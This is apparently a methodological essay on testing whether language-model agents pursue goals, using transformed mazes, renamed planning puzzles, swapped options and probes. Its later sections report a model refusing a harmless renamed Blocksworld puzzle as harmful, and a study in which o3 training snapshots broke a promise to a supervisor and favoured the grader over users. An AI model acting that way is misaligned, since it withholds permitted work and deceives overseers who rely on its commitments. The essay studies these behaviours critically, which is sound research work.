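The model received each maze as rows of symbols, with # for a wall, _ for an open square, A for its own position and G for the goal. Numbers labelled the rows and columns. Here is a small maze in this format, with its left-right reflection:

```
original          reflected

  0 1 2 3 4         0 1 2 3 4
0 # # # # #       0 # # # # #
1 # _ _ G #       1 # G _ _ #
2 # _ # # #       2 # # # _ #
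3 # A _ _ #       3 # _ _ A #
4 # # # # #       4 # # # # #
```

The solution is up, up, right, right in the original and up, up, left, left in the reflection. The instructions were to reach G in as few steps as possible and to answer with a single move. The model then received the updated grid, with no record of its earlier moves.

Arghal and colleagues used five grid sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, from 0 (no inner walls) to 1 (a maze without loops). They generated ten grids for each of the 30 combinations and ran the model ten times on each grid because its choices are partly random. A run ended when the model reached the goal or had made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest path requires. They set the model's reasoning effort to "low" because otherwise it did not finish reasoning about large, dense grids even with 10,000 tokens.

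Per-action accuracy, the share of moves that lie on a shortest path, fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. It was 100% in grids without inner walls and 66.6% in those with the densest walls.

### Four transformations

Each of the 300 grids had four variants: a reflection, a quarter-turn, a transposition, and a swap of the start and goal. The swap is generally not an isomorphism, but it preserves the length of the shortest path.

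For each transformation, Arghal and colleagues applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the 300 pairs. This test leaves out pairs with no difference, ranks the remaining differences by size, and compares the total rank of the increases with that of the decreases. The p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least as large as the one observed if an increase and a decrease of any given size were equally likely. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

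| Transformation | Success rate: p | Success rate: effect size | Accuracy: p | Accuracy: effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.582 | 0.059 | 0.784 | 0.022 |
| Quarter-turn | 0.311 | 0.103 | 0.838 | 0.016 |
| Transposition | 0.949 | 0.006 | 0.602 | 0.042 |
| Start and goal swapped | 0.391 | 0.085 | 0.179 | 0.109 |

None of the eight comparisons is close to statistically significant. Arghal and colleagues conclude on their ICML 2026 poster that the agent responds to the structure of the task and not to positional patterns in particular grids. Whether that follows depends on how they generated the grids.

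### An average that no agent can change

Suppose an agent reaches the goal only when the goal is to its right, and a program generates 300 mazes, half with the goal to the agent's right and half with it to the left. The agent succeeds in 150 mazes. After a left-right reflection, it fails in those 150 and succeeds in the other 150. Every result has flipped, but the success rate is still 50%. The signed-rank test gives p = 1 because there are 150 increases and 150 decreases of the same size.

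The wall-follower's average stayed the same under reflection for the same reason. The argument holds for every agent, as long as the program that generates the mazes is itself symmetric:

1. Let p(E) be the probability that the program generates maze E, and s(E) the agent's expected score in it. The transformation T pairs each maze E with exactly one maze T(E), leaving none over. The program is symmetric under T if p(T(E)) = p(E) for every maze.
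2. The average score is Σ p(E) s(E) in the original mazes and Σ p(E) s(T(E)) in the transformed ones.
3. By symmetry, the second sum equals Σ p(T(E)) s(T(E)). As E runs through all the mazes, so does T(E), hitting each one once. The two sums therefore contain the same terms in a different order, and the averages are equal.

These steps hold whatever the agent does. They also do not require T to be an isomorphism, so they apply to swapping the start and the goal if the program is equally likely to place them in either arrangement.

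A stronger result holds for reflections. Write d(E) = s(T(E)) − s(E) for the change in score. Reflecting a maze twice restores it, so

d(T(E)) = s(E) − s(T(E)) = −d(E).

Since E and T(E) are equally likely, an increase of any size is as likely as a decrease of that size. This is the null hypothesis of the signed-rank test, so with a symmetric program, about one reflection test in twenty will be significant at the 0.05 level whatever the agent does. The same is true of transpositions and swaps, which also undo themselves.

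A quarter-turn takes four repetitions to restore a maze, so the differences in success it produces can be skewed even though they average zero. If an agent's success rates in four successive orientations of a maze are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, three of the quarter-turns raise its success rate by 1/3 and the fourth lowers it by 1. With 300 such mazes, split evenly between the orientations, the signed-rank test would give a p of about 0.04. So the quarter-turn could in principle reveal something the other three transformations could not, but only for agents with this sort of uneven pattern.

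A model that follows rows of tokens more easily than columns would do worse on some mazes after transposition and better on equally many others. A symmetric program would therefore tend to produce a p-value like the 0.949 for transposition even if the text layout mattered a great deal.

### How the mazes were drawn

Arghal and colleagues call their grids random in the paper and "procedurally generated" in their code repository, but neither description specifies how the program places walls, starts and goals. In the paper, they also mention varied start and goal configurations in connection with another experiment on these grids. This suggests that the goal was not always in the same direction, but doesn't establish that all directions were equally likely.

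If they were, the comparison of averages is almost uninformative, but the results on the original mazes already rule out the crudest heuristics. A model that always went right could not have been 100% accurate in empty grids with goals on every side. A milder bias could still go unnoticed. For example, a model that made 98% correct moves when the goal was to its right and 60% when it was to its left would average 79%, almost exactly GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the largest grids.

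If the program had always put the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right, the perfect score in empty grids could have come from the rule "go down and right". But the generator would no longer be symmetric, and a left-right reflection would send an agent with this rule to the wrong corner. Equal performance on the original and reflected mazes would then be good evidence that the model does not use such a rule.

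An experimenter can create the second situation on purpose by generating only mazes with the goal up and to the right, as in the sixteen cheese mazes, and then transforming them. A preference for moving right or up would appear in the average. This precaution takes little effort, and its only drawback is that the original mazes are less varied.

### Comparing pairs with reruns

With a symmetric generator, the experimenter has to look at the size of the change within each pair, regardless of its direction. But results also vary between runs of the same maze. If a model's true success rate in a maze is 50%, the rate measured over ten runs has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so two batches of ten runs on that maze will often give different success rates.

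Fortunately, we can calculate this rerun noise. If the true success rates in a maze and its reflection are p and q, and the model runs n times on each, then

expected squared difference = (p − q)² + p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n.

The first term is due to the reflection and the other two are noise. The experimenter estimates the noise from the observed success rates, dividing by n − 1 instead of n to correct for using observed rates in place of true ones. The experimenter then subtracts this estimate from the squared difference and averages the results over all pairs. The square root of that average is the typical change in success rate that the reflection causes.

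An agent that succeeds half the time in every maze averages 50% before and after reflection, and so does the agent that only reaches goals to its right. For the right-only agent, the squared difference is 1 in every pair and the noise is 0, so the typical change is 100 percentage points. For the other agent, with ten runs per maze, the squared difference averages 0.05, but all of that is noise, so the typical change is 0.

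To check whether an estimated change could be due to chance, the experimenter can pool the twenty runs of each pair, split them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculate the estimate. Doing this a few thousand times shows how large the estimate tends to be when the transformation makes no difference.

Arghal and colleagues do not report how many pairs changed. Under the usual formulas for this test, their p-values and effect sizes are consistent with roughly 90 to 150 of the 300 pairs differing in success rate after each transformation, and 150 to 220 differing in accuracy. Random variation between runs might produce that many differences by itself, so these counts are not evidence of a bias. But they do not rule one out, just as the averages in the chess tests did not rule out hundreds of failures.

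Comparing individual moves would be more sensitive than comparing success. Because each prompt contains only the current grid, an experimenter can put the A on any open square, ask for a move ten times, and then do the same in the reflected maze. An equivariant model that goes up seven times and right three times in the original would go up about seven times and left about three times in the reflection. If the model instead goes up three times and right seven times in the reflection, it has a preference for moving right that the reflection did not reverse.

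Arghal and colleagues compare the model's choices with those of an optimal policy using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. The same divergence could be calculated between the model's choices in the two versions of a maze, after translating the moves, to measure how far the model is from equivariance. Here too, the experimenter should subtract the divergence between two batches of answers to the same prompt.

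A mismatch in moves is not always a mistake, as with the cheese-seeker that goes up before it goes sideways. So it makes sense to count mismatches separately when one of the moves does not follow a shortest path.

### How small a difference counts as none?

Even with an asymmetric generator, a high p-value does not show that a transformation has no effect. For example, two studies might both find that reflection lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point, the first with a standard error of 1.5 points (p = 0.50) and the second with a standard error of 4 points (p = 0.80). The second study has the higher p-value but is much weaker evidence of no effect, because its 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 5.6, compared with a fall of 3.5 to a rise of 1.5 in the first.

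An equivalence test is designed for this situation. The experimenter sets a margin in advance, which is the largest difference too small to matter, and concludes that two conditions are equivalent only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The usual method uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the first study passes and the second does not.

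An experimenter needs to justify the margin, and could do so with the results on grid size. The model's accuracy fell by 2.1 points from 7×7 to 9×9 grids, and by 0.7 points from 13×13 to 15×15. Either figure could serve as the margin, because a transformation that preserves difficulty should affect accuracy less than a real change in difficulty. The smaller margin would require many more runs.

An equivalence test should use the typical change per pair, and require the upper end of its confidence interval to be below the margin. Testing the average change instead does not solve the problem of a symmetric generator, and may make it worse by making a false conclusion look rigorous. With 10,000 mazes, the agent that only reaches goals to its right would have an average change close to zero, with a confidence interval of about 1.6 points on either side, so it would almost certainly pass with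 a margin of 5 points.

### Dead ends and stronger models

Rotating and reflecting the mazes does not help detect a rule that is itself symmetric, such as always taking the step that most reduces the straight-line distance to the goal. This rule makes no wrong moves in an empty grid but makes more as walls are added, and GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy also fell as walls were added. Arghal and colleagues also limited the length of runs because the model sometimes got stuck moving back and forth between squares, as this rule does at a dead end.

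An agent that aims for the goal but plans badly and cannot remember its last move might do the same. The places where the model got stuck would help to distinguish these possibilities, as in the cheese maze with the dead end. The released data include complete runs, so checking them would not require a new experiment.

Arghal and colleagues tried two stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, but only in a harder version of the task where fog hid squares the agent had not yet seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends, even though the prompt in this version included its past moves. Its reasoning focused on the current square. The researchers had planned to rotate and reflect these grids too, but decided not to because failures would have been too hard to interpret.

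No one appears to have published a repeat of the four transformations with a stronger model. A current model might solve all 300 grids and their transformed versions, which would make the statistics much simpler because there would be no gains and losses to cancel out. If it also took a shortest path through every maze with dead ends, that would rule out the distance-reducer.

### Maps decoded from the model's activations

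In a plain-language summary of their work, Arghal and colleagues write that an agent may fail because it has the wrong objective, has a mistaken view of its surroundings, or can't find the right moves. To tell these explanations apart, they tried to read the model's picture of the maze from its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing the text.

They used probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations from mazes whose contents are known. A probe takes the activations from just before the model starts to reason and the coordinates of a square, and predicts whether that square contains a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing. Small neural-network probes got about 70% of squares right, while simpler linear probes got 20% to 39%, depending on grid size.

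The resulting maps are blurry. The square the probe gave the highest probability of being the goal was correct 80% of the time in the smallest grids, but only 20% of the time in the largest. On average, it was 0.8 squares from the goal in the smallest grids and 2.3 in the largest.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. This share was 88.4% in the grids with the fewest inner walls and 37.4% in the densest. They conclude that inaccurate internal maps account for many of the failures, so those failures are not evidence that the agent lacks a goal.

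That is plausible, but the 57.9% needs a baseline. In open space, two of the four moves bring an agent closer to any goal outside its row and column, so a random move has a good chance of being right on a map unrelated to the model. The chance is highest where there are few walls, which is also where the decoded maps accounted for the most mistakes. Pairing each mistake with a decoded map from a different maze would show how much of the 57.9% is coincidence.

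The model's moves also fit the decoded maps less well overall than the real mazes, with 82.5% of moves right on the decoded map and 86.9% in the real maze, averaged over grid sizes. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having to pick one square each for the goal and the agent when the map shows several candidates. Allowing up to ten candidate positions raised the fit above that of the real maze, but each extra candidate also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

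A probe can find information that the model does not use. To test for this, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a maze where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, a method called activation patching. Patching one layer at a time at the tokens that the probes read did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched all layers at once at either the grid tokens or the last token before the answer. The decoded maps show that the activations contain the rough positions of the agent and goal, but it is unclear whether the model uses this information to choose its moves.

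The probes correctly identified 75% of squares before the model reasoned and 60% afterwards. Their accuracy at finding the goal's square fell from 83% to 56%. But accuracy at predicting the next move from the activations rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Before reasoning, a decoder predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. Random guessing is a weak baseline because paths through mazes often continue in the same direction.

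Nobody seems to have combined the probes with the transformations. If the model fails in a reflected maze and the decoded goal has not moved with the reflection, the model probably misread the grid. If the decoded goal is in the right place but the model still goes the wrong way, it is less likely to have misread the goal's position and more likely to have a directional habit or to have planned poorly.

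### A useless key

Arghal and colleagues also tested the model with keys, in a setup similar to Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests experiment. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, with 98.7% of its moves on a shortest path. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but picked up the key in 17% of them.

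Only about 3% of the model's moves left the shortest path, and 75% of those went towards the key. A wrong move has a fair chance of going towards the key by accident. The key was a mild distraction for the model, whereas keys strongly attracted the agent that collected them in preference to opening chests.

The third kind of maze had two equally short paths to the goal, one of which passed through a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent with no preference would very rarely favour one path so heavily in about 100 runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to rule out that the model had a habit of taking that path regardless of the key, for example because it might have preferred to start with a move to the right. The paper doesn't report how often the model took the same path when the key was absent.

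Arghal and colleagues also report that the model succeeded less often with the key present, in 71.4% of runs instead of 75.5%. Those percentages would fit 70 and 74 successes in 98 runs, a gap that could easily be chance. Runs with and without the key shared on average about 66% of the squares they visited, which the researchers consider a substantial difference. But if the model's path varies from run to run, two runs without a key will differ as well. Without knowing how much such reruns overlap, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the key.

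Rotating or reflecting the maze could not have revealed this attraction, because the key, like the red mark under the cheese, would have moved with the rest of the maze.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with goals from its training text, since collecting keys is common in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explains how keys open doors, describes when to fetch one, and includes an example maze in which the agent needs the key. Running the same mazes without that explanation, and with the key drawn as an unrelated letter, would help separate the two influences.

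## Renaming actions, objects and options for language models

Drawing the key as an unrelated letter would be a relabelling. Researchers have used planning puzzles to run many tests like this on language models. In these puzzles, they can replace every meaningful word and still check the answers with a program.

### Blocksworld in disguise

In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, the solver rearranges blocks into given stacks while holding only one block at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It can't move a block that has another on top.

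Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave models 600 puzzles with three to five blocks, then reworded the same puzzles in two ways. One version uses misleading words, so "pick up" becomes "attack", "stack" becomes "overcome", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. The other uses random strings. Both versions are isomorphic to the original, and the prompt states all the rules in the new terms, so the model doesn't have to guess what the names mean.

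Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 puzzles with the normal names, one with the misleading words and none with the random strings. An example that tracked the state of the blocks after every move raised the number solved with the misleading words to 54. *PlanBench* (2022), the benchmark that includes these puzzles, attributes such failures to pattern matching, on the grounds that a change of names should not affect reasoning.

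*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model that researchers trained on ordinary planning puzzles and then tested on disguised ones. It solved none of the disguised puzzles. It tended to ignore the new rules and answer with the original action names, much as the move-repeater in the turned maze kept making moves that had worked before.

Models that reason at length before answering began to do better on renamed puzzles. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that no ordinary language model reached 5% on the misleading version. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the normal puzzles, 52.8% of the misleading ones and 37.3% of those with random strings. It took an average of 40, 83 and 111 seconds per puzzle, respectively.

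Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score on the misleading version because it refused to answer, on the grounds that a response would be harmful. Words like "attack" and "pain" may have triggered the refusal. If so, the new names changed how the model interpreted the request, and the refusal is not evidence about its planning.

### Larger puzzles and newer models

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder tasks, and a 2026 revision added newer models. It tested models on 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks, and replaced all the names with random strings. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360. Renaming does not affect Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program.

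| Solver | Normal names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

These totals are more informative than the averages in the reflected mazes, where gains and losses could cancel out. Normal names carry meaning that random strings lack, so a model that relies on them should lose more tasks than it gains when random strings replace them. Small differences still mean little. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30 tasks in the Transport domain with normal names and 34 with random strings. The difference is probably due to chance.

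Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks overall, but it used substantially more reasoning tokens on the renamed ones and sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit. Isomorphic tasks need the same number of moves, but one can take a particular solver more work than another, as rotated objects did for Shepard and Metzler's subjects. With a lower limit, the same model would probably have failed more of the renamed tasks and looked more dependent on names. Studies like this should therefore report the limit and how often the model reached it.

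In its reasoning, the model also often identified the original puzzle behind the random strings. For example, it recognised Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules. It identified the original in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in the other four domains. Renaming therefore doesn't make all tasks equally unfamiliar, and a model may do well on some of them by recalling how to solve the original.

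Memory doesn't seem to explain the high score, though. In the per-domain results, the number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell by seven both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it did not (from 141 to 134). If recognition had kept the score up, the number should have fallen more in the unrecognised domains.

A model that recognises Sokoban under random names has found the isomorphism by itself, so it can't be relying on the names, but it may still be relying on a memorised strategy for Sokoban. To test for that, an experimenter would have to change a rule, for instance by letting the player pull boxes. The new task would not be isomorphic to the old one, so the experimenter would have to check its difficulty separately.

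### The choice of new names

A model's accuracy on a puzzle can vary widely with the names the puzzle uses. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) rewrote 300 Blocksworld puzzles using 15 sets of substitute names and gave them to QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. It solved 96% of the puzzles with normal names, but only 5% to 47% with substitute names, depending on the set.

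Performance fell most when the new names came from another coherent activity, such as gardening or a court case, or suggested actions that undo each other, such as "open" and "close". Unrelated words did less harm. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that connected words make it harder for the model to ignore their usual meanings. Someone who tested only one set of names could have concluded, depending on the set, that the model can barely handle renaming or that it handles it about half the time.

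When random strings replaced the original names, QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and needed about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for successful solutions under other renamings. The researchers suspect that a version with random strings was in the model's training data. For o1-preview, random strings had been the hardest version, although the prompt format had also changed. Experimenters therefore can't assume that meaningless names are neutral.

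Kharlapenko and colleagues also averaged the model's activations wherever it mentioned an action, and compared these averages across renamings. Over about the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning, the activations for "pick up" under its various names became more alike, while those for different actions became less alike. When they inserted activations from late in successful attempts into the early reasoning on other puzzles, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. The model apparently starts from a word's ordinary meaning and gradually replaces it with the word's role in the puzzle, so cutting its reasoning short would make it seem more dependent on names than it is.

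In October 2026, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names a quarter at a time. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld tasks at each stage:

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| none | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| all | 40.0% |

Renaming doesn't change the length of the shortest solution, so Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop in performance to how interpretable the names are. That is right, but the drop includes several kinds of failure. They report more malformed actions and more actions that the rules did not allow at that point. A model that miscopies a meaningless string may have had the right plan. A model that falls back on the old name is following a habit, and one that uses the new names in an impossible order has planned badly. It would help to count these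 errors separately, because only falling back on the old name would show a heuristic tied to names.

### Rewording the whole question

Experimenters can also reword a question without replacing its terms, but it is then harder to ensure that the problem stays the same. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of replacing "car" with "vehicle" in a premise, so that a conclusion about owning a car no longer follows. They avoid this by applying laws of logic and then translating the result into English. For instance, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The six models they tested still gave inconsistent answers, most of all when the rewrite changed the symbols or the conclusion.

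In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 19 science and mathematics problems, each in eight versions including the original. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave what they count as an invariant response in 79.6% of cases, and larger models did worse. But they scored each answer by how similar its text was to a reference solution, so an answer with a wrong number could score almost as well as a correct one. They also acknowledge that one version, which adds misleading comparisons, does not strictly preserve the problem's meaning. With so few problems, the study is weak evidence that smaller models are more consistent.

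*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested current models on 544 easy questions in families of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every repeat.

Part of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, even if all four questions are identical. Measuring the effect of the variants therefore requires comparing them with repeats of the same question, as with the reruns of the mazes. The variants may also change the objects or the layout, not just the wording, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model had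 got wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

### Swapping the options

All these tests measure whether a model can reach a goal set by the prompt. To find out what a model prefers, an experimenter can instead offer it two options that are both easy to take, then swap their labels.

Suppose a model chooses between outcomes X and Y, listed as options A and B. If it picks X in 90% of runs when X is option A and in 70% when X is option B, it prefers X, with some bias towards option A. If the figures are 90% and 10%, it picks A in 90% of runs whichever outcome A stands for, and it has shown no preference between the outcomes. Testing only with X as option A would give 90% in both cases and couldn't distinguish them. Since A usually comes first, the experimenter should also vary the order of the options independently of their letters.

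The same applies to games. For example, two players might each choose "share" or "keep". If both share, each gets 3 points, and if both keep, each gets 1. If only one keeps, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A model that usually chooses "share" may do so because of the joint result, or just because "share" is the friendlier word. If the experimenter swaps the two words without changing the points, a model that chooses based on the points will switch to "keep".

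A model that doesn't switch may have misread the game, because the words are now misleading. Misleading words made Blocksworld much harder for some models. Adding a version with neutral names and asking the model how many points each combination of choices would give would help check for this.

People's answers also depend on the order of options. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models with survey respondents, uses a question about attention to politics from the 2024 American National Election Studies. Reversing the options lowered the share of people who chose one answer by about 4.4 percentage points. The effects on models varied in size and direction. So people, and probably models too, can have an opinion and still show a small order effect.

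Perfect consistency can also mislead. On a set of reworded questions about values, people gave matching answers about 85% of the time, a model called Scout about 90%, and the other eight models 100%. A model that agreed with every statement would also score 100%. Opposing statements can expose this, because a model that agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". The answer should stay the same when a statement is reworded (invariance) and flip when it is reversed (equivariance). On personality questions, Scout repeated its answers about 93% of the time but contradicted itself on about 21% of opposing items.

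### When the grader and the user want different things

A model may not act in line with its survey answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when they write code. A model that tries to please the automated grader that scores its work during training behaves the same as one that tries to do what users or developers want, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, the researchers created a cue conflict in the models' beliefs.

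The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and style guides, about who prefers which coding style. In one case, the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, a choice that doesn't affect how the program runs. The documents describe only preferences, never how a model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The researchers avoided putting the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. In one trial that did put them in the prompt, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

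The first attempt taught a model the wishes of only one party at a time, and failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents saying that European law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it adopted the style. Its behaviour changed about as much whichever party the documents described. Giving two parties opposite wishes blocks this inference.

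The researchers also reversed who wanted what, using a second copy of the same model. The reversal matters because a model may already have a habit. Suppose three models use double quotation marks at these rates:

| Model | Grader wants double, users single | Grader wants single, users double | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always had a habit of double | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Follows the grader | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
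| Follows users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |

Without the second column, the habit would look exactly like obedience to the grader.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the two goals were swapped. The models were snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

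For coding style, they measure such differences in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, the gap in promise-breaking is about 4.2 for the late snapshot and 0.7 for the early one.

Comparing the two reversed versions also removes effects that both sets of documents share. For example, both sets made the early snapshot break far fewer promises than before, probably because both discuss honesty at length. A before-and-after comparison alone would have suggested that a model becomes more honest when it learns that the grader rewards finishing at any cost.

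The reversal cannot remove a bias towards one of the parties. If the documents about the grader are more convincing, the model will lean towards the grader in both versions. The researchers matched the documents for length and variety, but acknowledge that they can't exclude this. It matters less when they compare snapshots, since all the snapshots learned from the same documents. A fixed bias in the documents would not explain why, over 14 coding tests, the model's lean towards the grader grew during o3's training while the gaps between users, leadership and European law changed much less.

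The researchers also checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. It identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, as it had learned its role least well. Small gaps are therefore hard to interpret. The evidence about o3 is also limited to a single training run and mostly short tasks.

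Even a large gap doesn't show why a model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues deliberately group models that want approval for its own sake with models that want it as a means, for example to avoid being modified. An experimenter could distinguish the two by teaching the model that the grader's verdict no longer has consequences, much as Kenton and colleagues cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese.

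## The argument from unchanged behaviour to a goal, premise by premise

Researchers who rotate a maze or rename its parts usually reason as follows:

1. The transformed environment poses the same problem as the original.
2. An agent pursuing the goal would do as well there.
3. An agent following a heuristic would do worse.
4. This agent does as well.
5. So it is pursuing the goal.

Project Telos, which ran the maze experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, also uses the reverse argument. If an agent keeps going to the goal's old position after a transposition, the team infers that it was not pursuing the goal. This inference relies only on the first two premises and the observed failure.

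The argument from failure is valid as it stands. The argument from success needs a further premise, that the agent either pursues the intended goal or follows a heuristic. The corner-seeker does neither, because it pursues a proxy goal. To fix this, the third premise has to cover every alternative to the intended goal, which makes it much harder to defend.

### The same problem and the same performance

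For an isomorphism, the first premise follows from the proof that values and best actions carry over. Arghal and colleagues write that transforming the best policy for a grid gives the best policy for the transformed grid. This holds for their reflection, quarter-turn and transposition, but not always for their swap of start and goal.

One objection is that one of two isomorphic mazes may still be harder for a particular solver. The best reply is to measure the solver's ability in both, as the next part describes.

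The fourth premise, that the agent does as well in one maze as in the other, is also true of an agent that does equally badly in both, such as a mouse that moves at random. The agent therefore has to do well in both, and there is no agreed standard for how well. Project Telos mapped the move that GPT-OSS-20B would make from every square of some 9×9 grids. In one grid, the moves from two neighbouring squares led to each other, so an agent that entered either square would go back and forth forever. The team asks whether such a policy is good enough to count as goal-directed. The experimenter also has to compare results maze by maze, since an average can stay the same while every result changes.

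### When an agent with the goal fails

The second premise, that an agent pursuing the goal would do just as well, is false if the agent lacks an ability that the transformed maze requires. Everitt and colleagues deal with this by estimating how well an agent could do if it fully used its abilities. In their simplest task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging sixteen measurements of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm.

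They estimate the attainable return in four steps:

1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, many times over, and record its errors.
2. Take the blocks from a real run of the tower task and add one of these errors, drawn at random, to each true height.
3. Choose the two blocks with the largest estimates and record the true height of their tower.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results.

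Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 7 cm tall. The best two-block tower is 17 cm, and a random pair averages 16 cm. If the simulation gives 16.8 cm and the model's real towers average 16.4 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.4 − 16)/(16.8 − 16) = 0.5. A model that could measure perfectly would score only 0.4 for the same towers, because it could have reached 17 cm.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest of the eight models. On the tower task they fell slightly short of full goal-directedness, though the gap could be chance. In another task, models had to plan and build two towers of similar height while the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones. No model did this perfectly, but the same two models scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers as instructed but did no better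 than the other models on the whole task, so their scores were lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what it could have built.

If a model doesn't use its full ability on the separate parts either, the method underestimates its ability and gives it too high a score. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less persistence. This is supported by the fact that every model took more measurements per block when measuring was the whole task. A low score may also reflect a competing goal, because the score covers only the goal in the prompt. For example, a model trained to keep its answers short may stop measuring early.

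The same approach could work for mazes. Suppose a model solves 90% of the original mazes and 60% of the transposed ones, and random moves almost never succeed. The experimenter can test separately how well it locates the goal, recognises open squares and plans a path in the transposed layout. If a simulation based on these skills predicts 62% success, the model's score is 0.97, and its failures are poor evidence against the goal. If the simulation predicts 88%, the score is 0.68, and the failures are much stronger evidence.

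### How much a pass is worth

The third premise, that a heuristic would do worse, is false for any heuristic that shares the symmetry, such as following a wall through a rotated maze. The best reply is to give up certainty and treat a pass as evidence. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | goal) / P(pass | heuristic).

Suppose that "goal" and "heuristic" start at even odds, that an agent with the goal passes with probability 0.9, and that an agent with a heuristic passes with probability 0.3. A pass makes the odds 3 to 1, so the probability of the goal rises to 0.75. If heuristics pass 60% of the time, the same pass makes the odds only 1.5 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.6. An experimenter who doesn't know which heuristics could pass can't tell how strongly a pass supports the goal. One way to find out is to program a range of heuristics and run them through the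 test.

With the first set of numbers, a failure is stronger evidence against the goal than a pass is for it. A failure makes the odds of the goal 0.1 to 0.7, lowering the probability that the agent has it from 0.5 to 0.125. But if the turned maze is so hard to read that only half of the agents with the goal pass, a failure lowers the probability only to 0.42.

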